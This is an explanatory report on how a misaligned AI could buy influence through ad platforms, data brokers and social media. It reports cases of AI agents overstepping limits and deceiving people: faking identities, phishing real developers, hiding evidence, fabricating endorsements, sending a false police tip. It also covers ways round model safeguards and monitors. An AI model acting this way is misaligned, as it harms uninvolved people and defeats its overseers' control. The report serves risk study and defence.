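# How a misaligned AI could gain influence through existing advertising, data and social media systems

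## What is the threat, and why would it need no new capabilities?

Advertising platforms, markets in social media accounts, data brokers, survey panels and online labour sites all sell access to people. A customer can show a message to a chosen group, learn who belongs to it, or hire someone to speak to it. Most customers are businesses, charities and political campaigns, and some are fraudsters. The concern is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could also become a customer and buy influence to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

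A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A goal here means a result that the system's behaviour keeps tending towards, even when something gets in the way, and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Sometimes developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This is directly relevant to influence, because the training accidentally made the systems more persuasive. In other cases, a system learns the wrong lesson from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same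 place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or email, that carries out many steps without a person approving each one. It can fill in a form, pay an invoice and write to strangers, whereas a chatbot without tools can influence only the person typing to it.

### Skills and affordances

An AI's capabilities depend on its surroundings as well as its skill. An affordance is something the surroundings let an AI do, such as opening an ad account. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three levels of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any imaginable affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include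 whatever it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. For example, they describe a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can find an online calculator, so adding the numbers is a reachable capability. Extra affordances don't change a system's absolute capabilities, but they enlarge the other two.

The threat needs no new capabilities because a model can gain influence by getting access to existing systems. A model that writes good advertising copy can't reach anyone without an account and a way to pay. With a browser and a company card, it can use the skills it already has to reach millions of people through an ad platform.

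*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adds permissions, which are what the people in charge have authorised a system to do. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts but not have permission to publish any. The playbook advises limiting affordances and permissions to what the task needs, partly because people can check and change both today, while a model's inner tendencies remain poorly understood. This advice is sound but hard to apply to a browser, which is a very broad affordance. An agent that needs a browser to book travel can also use it to open an advertising platform's sign-up page.

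The services on sale make up influence infrastructure, meaning existing services that help someone reach, study or persuade many people. The idea is older than AI agents. In *Weaponizing the Digital Influence Machine*, Nadler, Crain and Donovan (2018) applied a similar one to the data collection and targeting systems that ad platforms, web publishers and other intermediaries had built, and warned that anti-democratic groups could use them for political ends. Defenders should look for chokepoints, which are steps that many routes to influence must pass through and that someone can control. A step that is easy to bypass doesn't qualify, even if the check there is strict. Payment is an obvious candidate, since ads, data and hired help all cost money.

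### Why an AI might seek influence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates an old argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further if it gains resources, keeps running and stops others from interfering, so a system that pursues its goal hard enough can be expected to try to do all three. Influence over people would help with each of these. A system could get money or access by persuading the people who control them, or try to turn its users against a decision to shut it down or retrain it.

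There is little evidence that real systems behave this way. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies and rated the cases for self-preservation and persuasion each "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports them but has serious flaws, chiefly that it comes from artificial settings. The rating describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability. It also covers only models available up to mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed those.

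A misaligned AI might also seek influence to weaken the rules and safeguards that bind it. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, work through cases such as a chief executive who relaxes safety standards under pressure and a security analyst who suppresses alerts. They asked eight researchers to rank five such scenarios by risk, and the researchers disagreed so much that almost every scenario received every rank. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of risky model behaviours, includes a similar case, in which a model describes safety measures to decision-makers as needlessly restrictive. Both works concern an AI that directly addresses a few well-placed people, and Levy and colleagues expressly leave persuading the mass public to social scientists. Swaying public opinion is a slower way to influence the same decisions, since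 legislators listen to voters and companies listen to customers.

The most ordinary motive is to finish a task, which requires no drive to survive and no stake in regulation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents can escape control even when their task is legitimate and solvable, and concludes that long-running agents need their prohibitions maintained as carefully as their objectives. In July 2026 an agent under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to the agent's pursuit of its assigned exercise. AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the case shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Still, this motive has the most direct evidence. An agent told to raise sales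 or win a planning permit has an everyday reason to try to influence public opinion, and may not have a clear idea of where its employer would want it to stop.

### The argument step by step

The argument that today's agents could use influence infrastructure has four premises:

1. Services exist that let a customer reach, study and persuade large numbers of people.
2. The sellers deal with strangers.
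3. A customer can run the services through software, without meeting anyone.
4. Current AI agents can operate that software.

Nobody seriously disputes that commercial services for online influence exist. *#DigitalDeceit* (Ghosh and Scott, 2018) lists the tools available to propagandists: behavioural data collection, advertising platforms, search engine optimisation, social media management software and algorithmic ad buying. Much of this was already automated. A summary of their work from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, describes management services that automatically prepared messages for different audiences and handled several channels at once. Both accounts concern human customers, so they are evidence of what the software could do for an AI, but not of whether a seller would accept an AI as a buyer.

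Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents still failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In the AISI case five months later, an agent researched its targets, ran several identities and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. The premise that agents can operate software now looks sound for ordinary web services.

The claim that sellers deal with strangers is the weakest of the four. Many services ask for a working phone number, a payment card or an identity document. A human buyer usually has these, but an AI has to borrow them, be given them or fake them. Bengio and colleagues noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Checks vary in strictness, so whether an AI could pass them has to be established for each service. An agent that a company has already put in charge of its accounts may never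 face them.

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that a misaligned AI could use these services. For the use to be dangerous, the AI must also find money and go unnoticed by its developer, the platform and the bank for long enough to matter. Its messages must also change what people believe or do, which is the most doubtful condition. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread or works better than manipulation by humans. They also point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. This is why an AI would need ad platforms, but it also limits what an AI with a small budget could achieve.

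### Two neighbouring threats

This threat differs from propaganda that people produce using AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes campaigns in which a person or a state chooses the aim and AI agents carry it out. It predicts harm especially where recommendation systems and ad markets reward coordinated messages of unclear origin. A misaligned AI would exploit the same conditions through the same services. A human propagandist has a legal identity, a bank account and colleagues, but may fear prosecution. An AI acting alone lacks those advantages by default, and the threat of prison does not deter it. However, its developer may be able to read its logs and switch it off, which nobody can do to a foreign intelligence service. Past human campaigns are therefore good evidence of what the services offer and cost, but much weaker evidence that an AI could buy them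 unaided.

The other related threat is a future AI so persuasive that it could gain influence through conversation alone, without any infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this possibility in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* in 2020, and thought the extreme version unlikely. He described six kinds of tool. The one closest to today's infrastructure is the "analyzer", which uses audience data and A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a message) to design and target propaganda. The others were news feeds, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader, drugs, and inputs crafted to sway other AIs. Kokotajlo expected slow, modest progress but argued that it would still matter, since even a 10% gain in how well an idea spreads is large across a population. He thought the tools might improve faster than people's defences, mainly because they improve along with AI and large-scale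 data collection, both of which were advancing fast. He added that software can learn constantly from a whole population, whereas older propagandists had to wait for late and noisy signals. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In Kokotajlo's essay, the tools mostly serve ideologies, advertisers and governments. The worry that an AI would use them for its own ends came later, and became practical once models could act as agents. Barnes, writing in 2021, was more sceptical about the channels themselves and thought the effects of existing social media persuasion were probably overblown. That doubt applies fully to a misaligned AI, because if ads and posts move people only a little when a political party pays for them, they will do no more when an AI pays. The threat depends on the quantity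 and aim of the messages, which need be no better than a competent campaigner would write. Evidence against superhuman persuasion therefore would not weaken it, but evidence that campaigns in general achieve little would weaken it a good deal.

A misaligned AI might have reason to use ads even though chatbots already talk to hundreds of millions of people. The developer can inspect chatbot conversations and retrain the model, while outside services offer an audience the developer can't see. An agent working for a single company also has no access to those conversations.

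### Five functions of influence infrastructure

Influence infrastructure can do five things for an AI:

- **Paid reach:** advertising puts a message in front of people who never asked for it.
- **Accounts:** profiles on social media let the AI post, reply and appear to be a person, or many people.
- **Personal data:** brokers and ad platforms hold information on who people are, where they live and what they care about.
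- **Feedback on messages:** survey panels and ad statistics show which wording works, and on whom.
- **People who act on the AI's behalf:** freelancers, influencers or volunteers do what software cannot, often without knowing whom they serve.

Data, reach and feedback correspond to the technologies for surveillance, targeting and testing that *Weaponizing the digital influence machine* grouped together in 2018. Accounts and human helpers matter more to an AI customer than to a political campaign. They are a convenience for a campaign, which already has members and a public face, but an AI can only get these from outside.

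An invented case shows how the functions might combine. A furniture retailer lets an AI agent run its marketing, with a budget and access to the company's ad account. A regional parliament is considering a bill that would require a person to approve every purchase an AI agent makes. The agent has been told to keep campaigns running without delay, and it comes to treat the bill as an obstacle. It buys data on small-business owners in a few districts, pays a survey panel to compare several messages about the cost of red tape, and runs the most effective one as an ad. The retailer is a real company that passed the platform's identity check long ago, so the check raises no alarm. The agent also uses fake shopkeeper accounts to repeat the message under local news stories, and it hires a freelancer, who believes he is working for a trade group, to speak against the bill at a public hearing. A junior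 marketing employee could do each of these tasks. The retailer's managers see slightly high advertising spending and good sales figures. The parliamentary committee drops the approval rule, and nobody involved could say whether the campaign made any difference.

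## What have AI agents already done with accounts, messages and real people?

AI agents have already opened accounts under invented names, written to strangers and published an attack on someone who got in their way. In some cases nobody had asked them to. In others, people planned an influence campaign and used agents to run it. Only the unrequested acts are evidence of what agents are inclined to do, since the campaigns depended on people to supply the aim and the money and so are evidence only of what agents can do with that support. Treating both kinds of case as the same would make the threat look better established than it is, because people directed the larger campaigns and most of the agents that acted unasked failed.

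### The AI Security Institute incident

The best documented case took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, while AISI was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. In each capture-the-flag exercise, an agent had to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

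AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking). It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models with safety training had not seemed to need that instruction. Some of the instructions also mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). This mistake explains only part of what followed, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

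In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched the site for a project the machine might be downloading from. It chose one whose maintainers, the people who approve changes to the software, had no connection to the test. Mythos 5 was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target will later install. It used anonymity tools to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it also emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user.

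An outside developer then examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent responded by rewriting its code history to remove the evidence. It also said the malicious part had got in by accident, and posted endorsements from fake accounts, whose stated owners do not exist or do not run them. It timed the endorsements to look like independent feedback. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent tried to put the malicious code back in while appearing to correct the problem. The maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing when the run ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

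AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they should not be read as separate incidents. XenoSpectrum reports that in the other eight Mythos 5 runs Anthropic found mainly ordinary hacking, with the model repeatedly guessing at the evaluation computer's password in six and trying to plant instructions to steer an AI code reviewer in five. The evidence of invented people and staged support therefore comes from very few runs.

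Agents in separate runs also found each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This matters for influence because an agent can use an account with some history without having built that history itself.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It warned that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. But it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

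### Did the agent treat its targets as real?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the incident mainly shows that the model was confused. In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published experiments that replayed the incident without real internet access.

A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it to indicate that the internet was real and the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of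 scope, but it still attacked. With 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits brought this down to 3 replays out of 25. The researchers found even three worrying, but the drop is large. Evidence of harm had failed to produce such a drop, so the result supports the advice on prohibitions in *The Missing Boundary*.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that the model made, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think a pull towards finishing the task probably caused it, but they can't confirm this without information about how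 Anthropic trained the model.

Timing seems to have mattered in Anthropic's replays. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The share fell to 13% when Anthropic added a remark to the model's earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" sets in. This would help explain why AISI's edits, made when the attack was ready to launch, had so little effect. But the two sets of edits also differed in kind, because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning while AISI mostly changed the facts in front of it.

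Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic rated the dishonesty worse than any in its earlier incidents or internal tests, where it had not seen this kind of deception aimed at real people. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe than when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because this time the model had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it relied on a Claude model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. However, AISI's separate experiments support its main finding, that Mythos 5 rarely stopped once it had started. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for independent review.

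### How other models behaved

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent assigned a hacking exercise could attack an uninvolved third party. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the main reason for holding back found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
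|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might try if success looked more likely. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on the plan after it found that email was blocked and that creating a GitHub account required solving a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out software). Sign-up checks can evidently stop an agent that has no moral objection to the plan, although the same model got past them in the real incident.

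Fake identities were also more common than the table suggests. Opus 4.8 created one in 27% of its runs, although it attempted delivery in only 8%. It often reached the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so longer runs might have produced more fake identities and more delivery attempts.

Newer Anthropic models did much better, and the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI points out that the newer models more often recognise that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently when it is placing ads for a shop. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also a poor guide to what the model would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were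 fabricated.

Models sometimes seem to think they are in a simulation even outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed signs of this in the company's internal use. That share is small, but an agent that thinks its audience is simulated has little reason to restrain itself.

### Other cases of agents acting unasked

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, using the form on a police website. The company was testing the model and had not intended it to contact anyone. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and that the tip was marked as spam. The case is fairly strong evidence of autonomy, because Anthropic disclosed it against its own interest. It is weak evidence about influence, because it involved one false tip rather than a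 campaign. The company took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. That delay is more relevant here, because it suggests that a developer that can read all of an agent's logs may still not notice a single odd message.

A case from February 2026 is closer to influence but much less certain. An account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a maintainer turned it down, the agent published an attack on him. Rosa Del Mar's *Open-Source Contribution Workflow As An Attack Surface (Pr-To-Reputation Escalation)* (2026) records that some observers questioned how autonomous the agent had been, since a person could produce the same behaviour by prompting it. The case therefore shows that an agent can publish an attack on a named person,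 but it is poor evidence that an agent would choose to do so.

At least one agent has succeeded through persistence. Using a real contributor's account, it sent a series of faulty changes to Linux projects, including one to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora Linux. When maintainers objected, it gave one plausible justification after another until a maintainer gave in and merged the fix. It succeeded by outlasting a volunteer, without an invented identity or great skill in argument. Because the account belonged to a real person, it is harder to tell how much the agent did unprompted.

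Serious incidents seem rare in the records that developers have checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, drawn largely from the company's own tests and training environments. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the four cases Anthropic already knew of, in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems, and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The search did not cover AISI's incident. Neither search provides much evidence about agents working for customers, who have the advertising budgets and social media accounts.

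### Campaigns that people ordered

In September 2026, The New York Times described Iranian, Chinese and Israeli influence campaigns in which AI agents opened the accounts and coordinated the posts. The Iranian accounts gained nearly 80,000 followers, although officials considered the work crude.

These campaigns are good evidence that software can now do the routine work of running a network of accounts. This is the evidence most relevant to an AI acting alone, which would have to do that work without staff. The rest of the evidence applies poorly to such an AI, because people chose the campaigns' aims and could supply money, phones and replacement accounts, or step in when the software failed. An AI without such backers might instead buy ready-made accounts, in a market with its own prices and weak points.

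The follower count can also overstate the accounts' influence, because one person can follow several accounts, some followers may be fake, and people can follow an account without changing their minds. The officials' low opinion of the work is only partly reassuring, because if crude accounts can attract tens of thousands of followers, poor quality isn't what limits reach.

In other cases, the orders came from hacking groups. Bot Mutiny summarises a WIRED report in which the security company CrowdStrike says four groups used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek in attacks between May and August 2026. The groups often got around the models' safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Mythos 5 came up with a similar explanation on its own, that its targets were part of an exercise. A safeguard that relies on the model to judge whether a target is real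 can fail whether or not someone deceives the model.

The DeepSeek models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The developer then can't read the logs or switch the model off, which would remove one of the main disadvantages a misaligned AI has compared with a human propagandist.

### From finishing a task to pursuing a lasting aim

In AISI's incident, the agent used deception as a means to capture a flag, although nobody had told it to deceive. No agent tried to break out of the test environment into AISI's other systems, as a system trying to secure its own survival might well have done. The incident is therefore weak evidence that current models have long-term goals of their own or want influence for its own sake.

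The Mythos 5 case is much better evidence about skills, which don't depend on the motive. An agent that can invent supporters for a code change can also invent them for a planning application. It can also keep up the pretence when challenged, which is harder than writing the first message. But Mythos 5 was addressing only a handful of people, and they didn't believe it. Nobody has yet tested whether an agent could keep up such a pretence before a large audience for months.

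An agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last, so a lasting aim would also have to carry over between runs. The incident suggests how this might happen. Mythos 5 kept its plan whenever a summary replaced its history, and later agents used the notes and accounts it left on GitHub. But AISI had given all those agents the same exercise, so they already shared the aim, and the notes gave them methods and logins. Nobody has shown that such notes could give a new aim to an agent with a different assignment.

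An AI with a long-term goal would probably behave less recklessly too. Mythos 5 had one target and a limited number of tokens, so it had little to gain by waiting. An AI that wanted to shape a law over two years would have good reason to avoid malware, arguments with strangers and anything else likely to expose it. That people caught Mythos 5 is therefore only mildly reassuring about a more patient system. However, the momentum that Anthropic describes built up during a task with a definite end. Changing public opinion has no clear end, and it's an open question whether an agent would pursue such a vague goal as persistently.

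The evidence is most relevant to the case in between, where an agent has a legitimate assignment that lasts for months and depends on other people's decisions. Even without a secret goal, such an agent would treat the people in its way as obstacles and find reasons to think this was acceptable if it behaved as Mythos 5 did.

### What stopped the attempts

People provided most of the defence in AISI's case. GitHub doesn't run its automatic checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and Red Sky Alliance says this is the only reason the reviewer had a chance to catch the code. The outside developer who warned about the code had opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer didn't give in when what looked like several people vouched for it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

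On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the runs within about an hour. According to Risky Bulletin, the traffic looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. General security monitoring caught it, as AISI had no live monitoring of what the agents were doing. The Record reports that a smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue and wrote that it would not assist with social engineering. With live monitoring, someone might have acted on this possible warning.

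The model's restraint helped a little. Risky Bulletin mentions that the model stopped itself from attacking PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is plausible for malware, which such safeguards exist to catch, but a cyber filter would have much less to detect in a campaign of emails and endorsements with no malicious code. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's other incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the reasoning made the action sound legitimate.

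Both organisations have since restricted their agents' internet access. Anthropic suspended live access for its internal evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI put tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring of runs in place before it resumed most of its testing in the autumn. These measures protect test environments, but a company that uses an agent to run its marketing can't cut off its internet access, because the agent needs it for the job.

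Nothing stopped the agent from publishing its attack on the matplotlib maintainer. In a software project, a person must approve changes before they are accepted, and that requirement saved the project Mythos 5 attacked. Blogs and social media accounts usually have no such requirement, so people can object to a post only after others have read it.

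## What could an AI do with online advertising, and would verifying advertisers stop it?

Advertising platforms sell access to an audience, which a new blog lacks, but unlike most blogs, they check a message before anyone sees it. A misaligned AI could buy that access as a shop or a political party does, and software can already carry out most of the steps of buying ads. Many regulators want platforms to adopt advertiser verification, an identity check that advertisers must pass before their ads run. The evidence on how well this works is almost entirely about scams, and most of it comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

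### How an ad reaches a person

Buying an ad on Facebook or Instagram involves six steps:

1. The advertiser opens an account. For most ads an ordinary user account is enough, and that takes an email address or phone number plus a name and birthdate that the user types in.
2. The advertiser adds a way to pay and sets a budget for each day or for the whole campaign. The platform usually charges per impression, which is one showing of the ad, and sometimes per click.
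3. The advertiser writes the ad and chooses an objective, such as clicks, and an audience. It can describe the audience by age, place or interests, or upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers for the platform to match with its users.
4. The platform reviews the ad against its rules.
5. Whenever someone in the audience is due to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person.
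6. The platform shows the winning ad and reports the results to the advertiser almost live.

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes most of this process. The detail about accounts comes from a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management carried.

An ad with a high relevance score can win the auction over a higher bid. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta, explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that the platform combines this score with the bid. Its models predict how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, and estimate the ad's quality from its content and past feedback.

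For political messages the effect can be large. Ali and colleagues spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads, using the same target audience and budget for each side. Over 65% of the people shown ads with content from Democratic campaigns were registered Democrats, compared with under 40% of those shown ads with Republican content. When the researchers targeted conservative users, an ad for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per thousand impressions and an ad for Donald Trump cost $10.98. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 650,000 impressions for Sanders and 910,000 for Trump.

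The researchers then ran ads that looked neutral to users but led Facebook's system to associate them with a candidate's website. The skew remained, so Facebook's predictions caused at least part of it before any user had reacted. The skew didn't appear when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns. Both the prices and the system date from 2019.

An AI buying ads would probably face the same price difference, paying less to reach people who already lean its way than to reach its opponents. This suits a campaign to rouse supporters better than one to convert doubters. The AI also wouldn't need to work out who is receptive, because the platform's prediction system does that for every advertiser.

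### What software can already do

For years, programs have placed ads through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one piece of software operate another. In 2025 and 2026 the large platforms added connectors for AI agents. These use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. According to PPC Land (2026), Google released its connector in October 2025, Amazon began a closed test in November, and Meta opened its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT in April 2026.

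Meta's connector gives an agent the most freedom. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) announced in July that any developer with a Meta app could use it. An agent can use it to create and edit campaigns, build audiences, run experiments and read results by age and gender. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) describes tools that can also create accounts and read billing data, but only partners that already hold API credentials can use them. The current release of Google's official connector can only read data, but Google also offers a coding assistant that can write programs to change campaigns through the ordinary API.

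According to Meta's *Bidding*, the ad auction works the same way for ads that software creates, so AI agents suffer no penalty. They may have an advantage in running campaigns. *AdCoEvo* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that adjusted ad delivery as results came in. In one test environment, the team cut the cost of each customer action by about 7% compared with fixed rules drawn from human experience. This could be harder to do in a live market, where rivals adapt.

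Software can also improve the ad itself. *TextBO* (2025) sets out a loop in which one AI system writes an ad, the platform shows it to users, and the responses guide the next version. If π stands for the instructions given to the ad-writing system, Φ(π) for the resulting ad and y for the response of a user x, the aim is to find the instructions that maximise

J(π) = E[r(y(Φ(π), x))].

Here r is a rule that scores a response, such as a click or a purchase, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the users who see the ad. An advertiser could score petition signatures as easily as shoe sales. But the loop can only improve what the advertiser can measure, and a click is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind.

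Opening the first ad account and finding money for ads are harder to automate than any later step. A company that connects an agent to its ad account has already done both. The company can restrict the agent to reading data or require approval for changes. Levitan and Patel recommend starting with these restrictions and widening access as trust grows. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) also lists an activity log of changes to the account. These controls are useful against a misaligned AI, but the company has to turn on the restrictions and read the log.

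### What ads offer that fake accounts do not

An AI can buy reach through online advertising. A new fake account has no followers, so its posts spread only if people share them or recommendation systems promote them. An advertiser pays for each showing, so an ad's reach rises with the budget from the first day. However, the platform doesn't promise which members of the audience will see the ad, and it can stop the campaign.

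The other advantage is fast feedback from real people. Meta offers A/B tests, which randomly assign the version of a campaign each user is eligible to see. It also offers lift tests, which measure the ads' effect by withholding the campaign from a random group.

The difference matters to anyone trying to learn which message persuades. In an A/B test, the delivery system chooses who sees each version, and it may show one of them to a more receptive audience. Burtch and colleagues checked 181,890 A/B tests for differences between the audiences, using traits such as age and activity on the platform as well as Meta's internal profile of each user. The gap exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference in 22% of the comparisons, compared with 0.16% of those in 3,204 lift tests.

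An AI that took A/B results at face value could therefore conclude that an ad succeeded because of its wording when the targeting was the cause. This usually wouldn't matter in practice, since the AI would get the same targeting when it ran the winning ad. A lift test gives better evidence of what an ad caused, usually website visits, app installations or purchases. Meta also has a version that surveys people about a brand, which comes closer to measuring opinion but doesn't show whether ads change votes.

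### What ads expose

An advertiser leaves a payment record, submits its message to the platform and, on Meta and Google, appears in a public archive, all of which someone running fake accounts can avoid.

Payment records help only if someone checks them. During the 2016 US presidential election, some Russian advertisers who posed as American activists paid Facebook in rubles. Meta has since tightened its rules for companies that buy ads for others. *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026) requires them to keep each advertiser in a separate account unless they meet set conditions or Meta agrees otherwise. This makes it harder to hide one customer's spending among that of others. If an agent operates inside a real company, however, the payment records lead to that company, which has a reason to advertise.

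Ad review is largely automatic. Google's *Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked over 99% of rule-breaking ads in 2025 before anyone saw them, although Google can only count the violations it found. Review systems are improving. In a live test, *ARGUS* (2026), an AI reviewer that adapts to changing ad policies, cut the rate of missed violations by 35.2% and wrongly flagged few honest ads.

Platforms don't always ban advertisers they find suspicious. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters, found that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to those it suspected but was less sure about. Fortune (2025) adds that Meta capped the revenue it would give up in a crackdown on suspicious ads at 0.15%, or about $135 million. With a 95% threshold, Meta would be unlikely to ban an AI whose ads merely looked odd.

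Meta's Ad Library, launched in 2018, lets anyone search the ads on its platforms, and regulators in Japan used it to look for scams. According to the internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta staff then identified what Japanese users searched for in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called this "regulatory theater". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that it was not misleading, because an ad removed from the library also disappears from the platforms.

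Even a complete ad library is less useful for finding persuasion than for finding scams. A searcher can find scams by looking for phrases like "guaranteed profit", but an ad complaining about the cost of regulation uses the same words as hundreds of honest ads.

### What Meta found when it tested verification

According to the same documents, Meta staff privately believed that know-your-customer checks, which have long been standard in banking, were effective against scams. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Meta estimated that it would need less than six weeks to introduce universal advertiser verification in any country where it operates.

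Because of the cost, Meta chose to accept universal advertiser verification only where lawmakers required it. The company estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach about $7.9 billion a year, which would soon exceed the cost of the checks.

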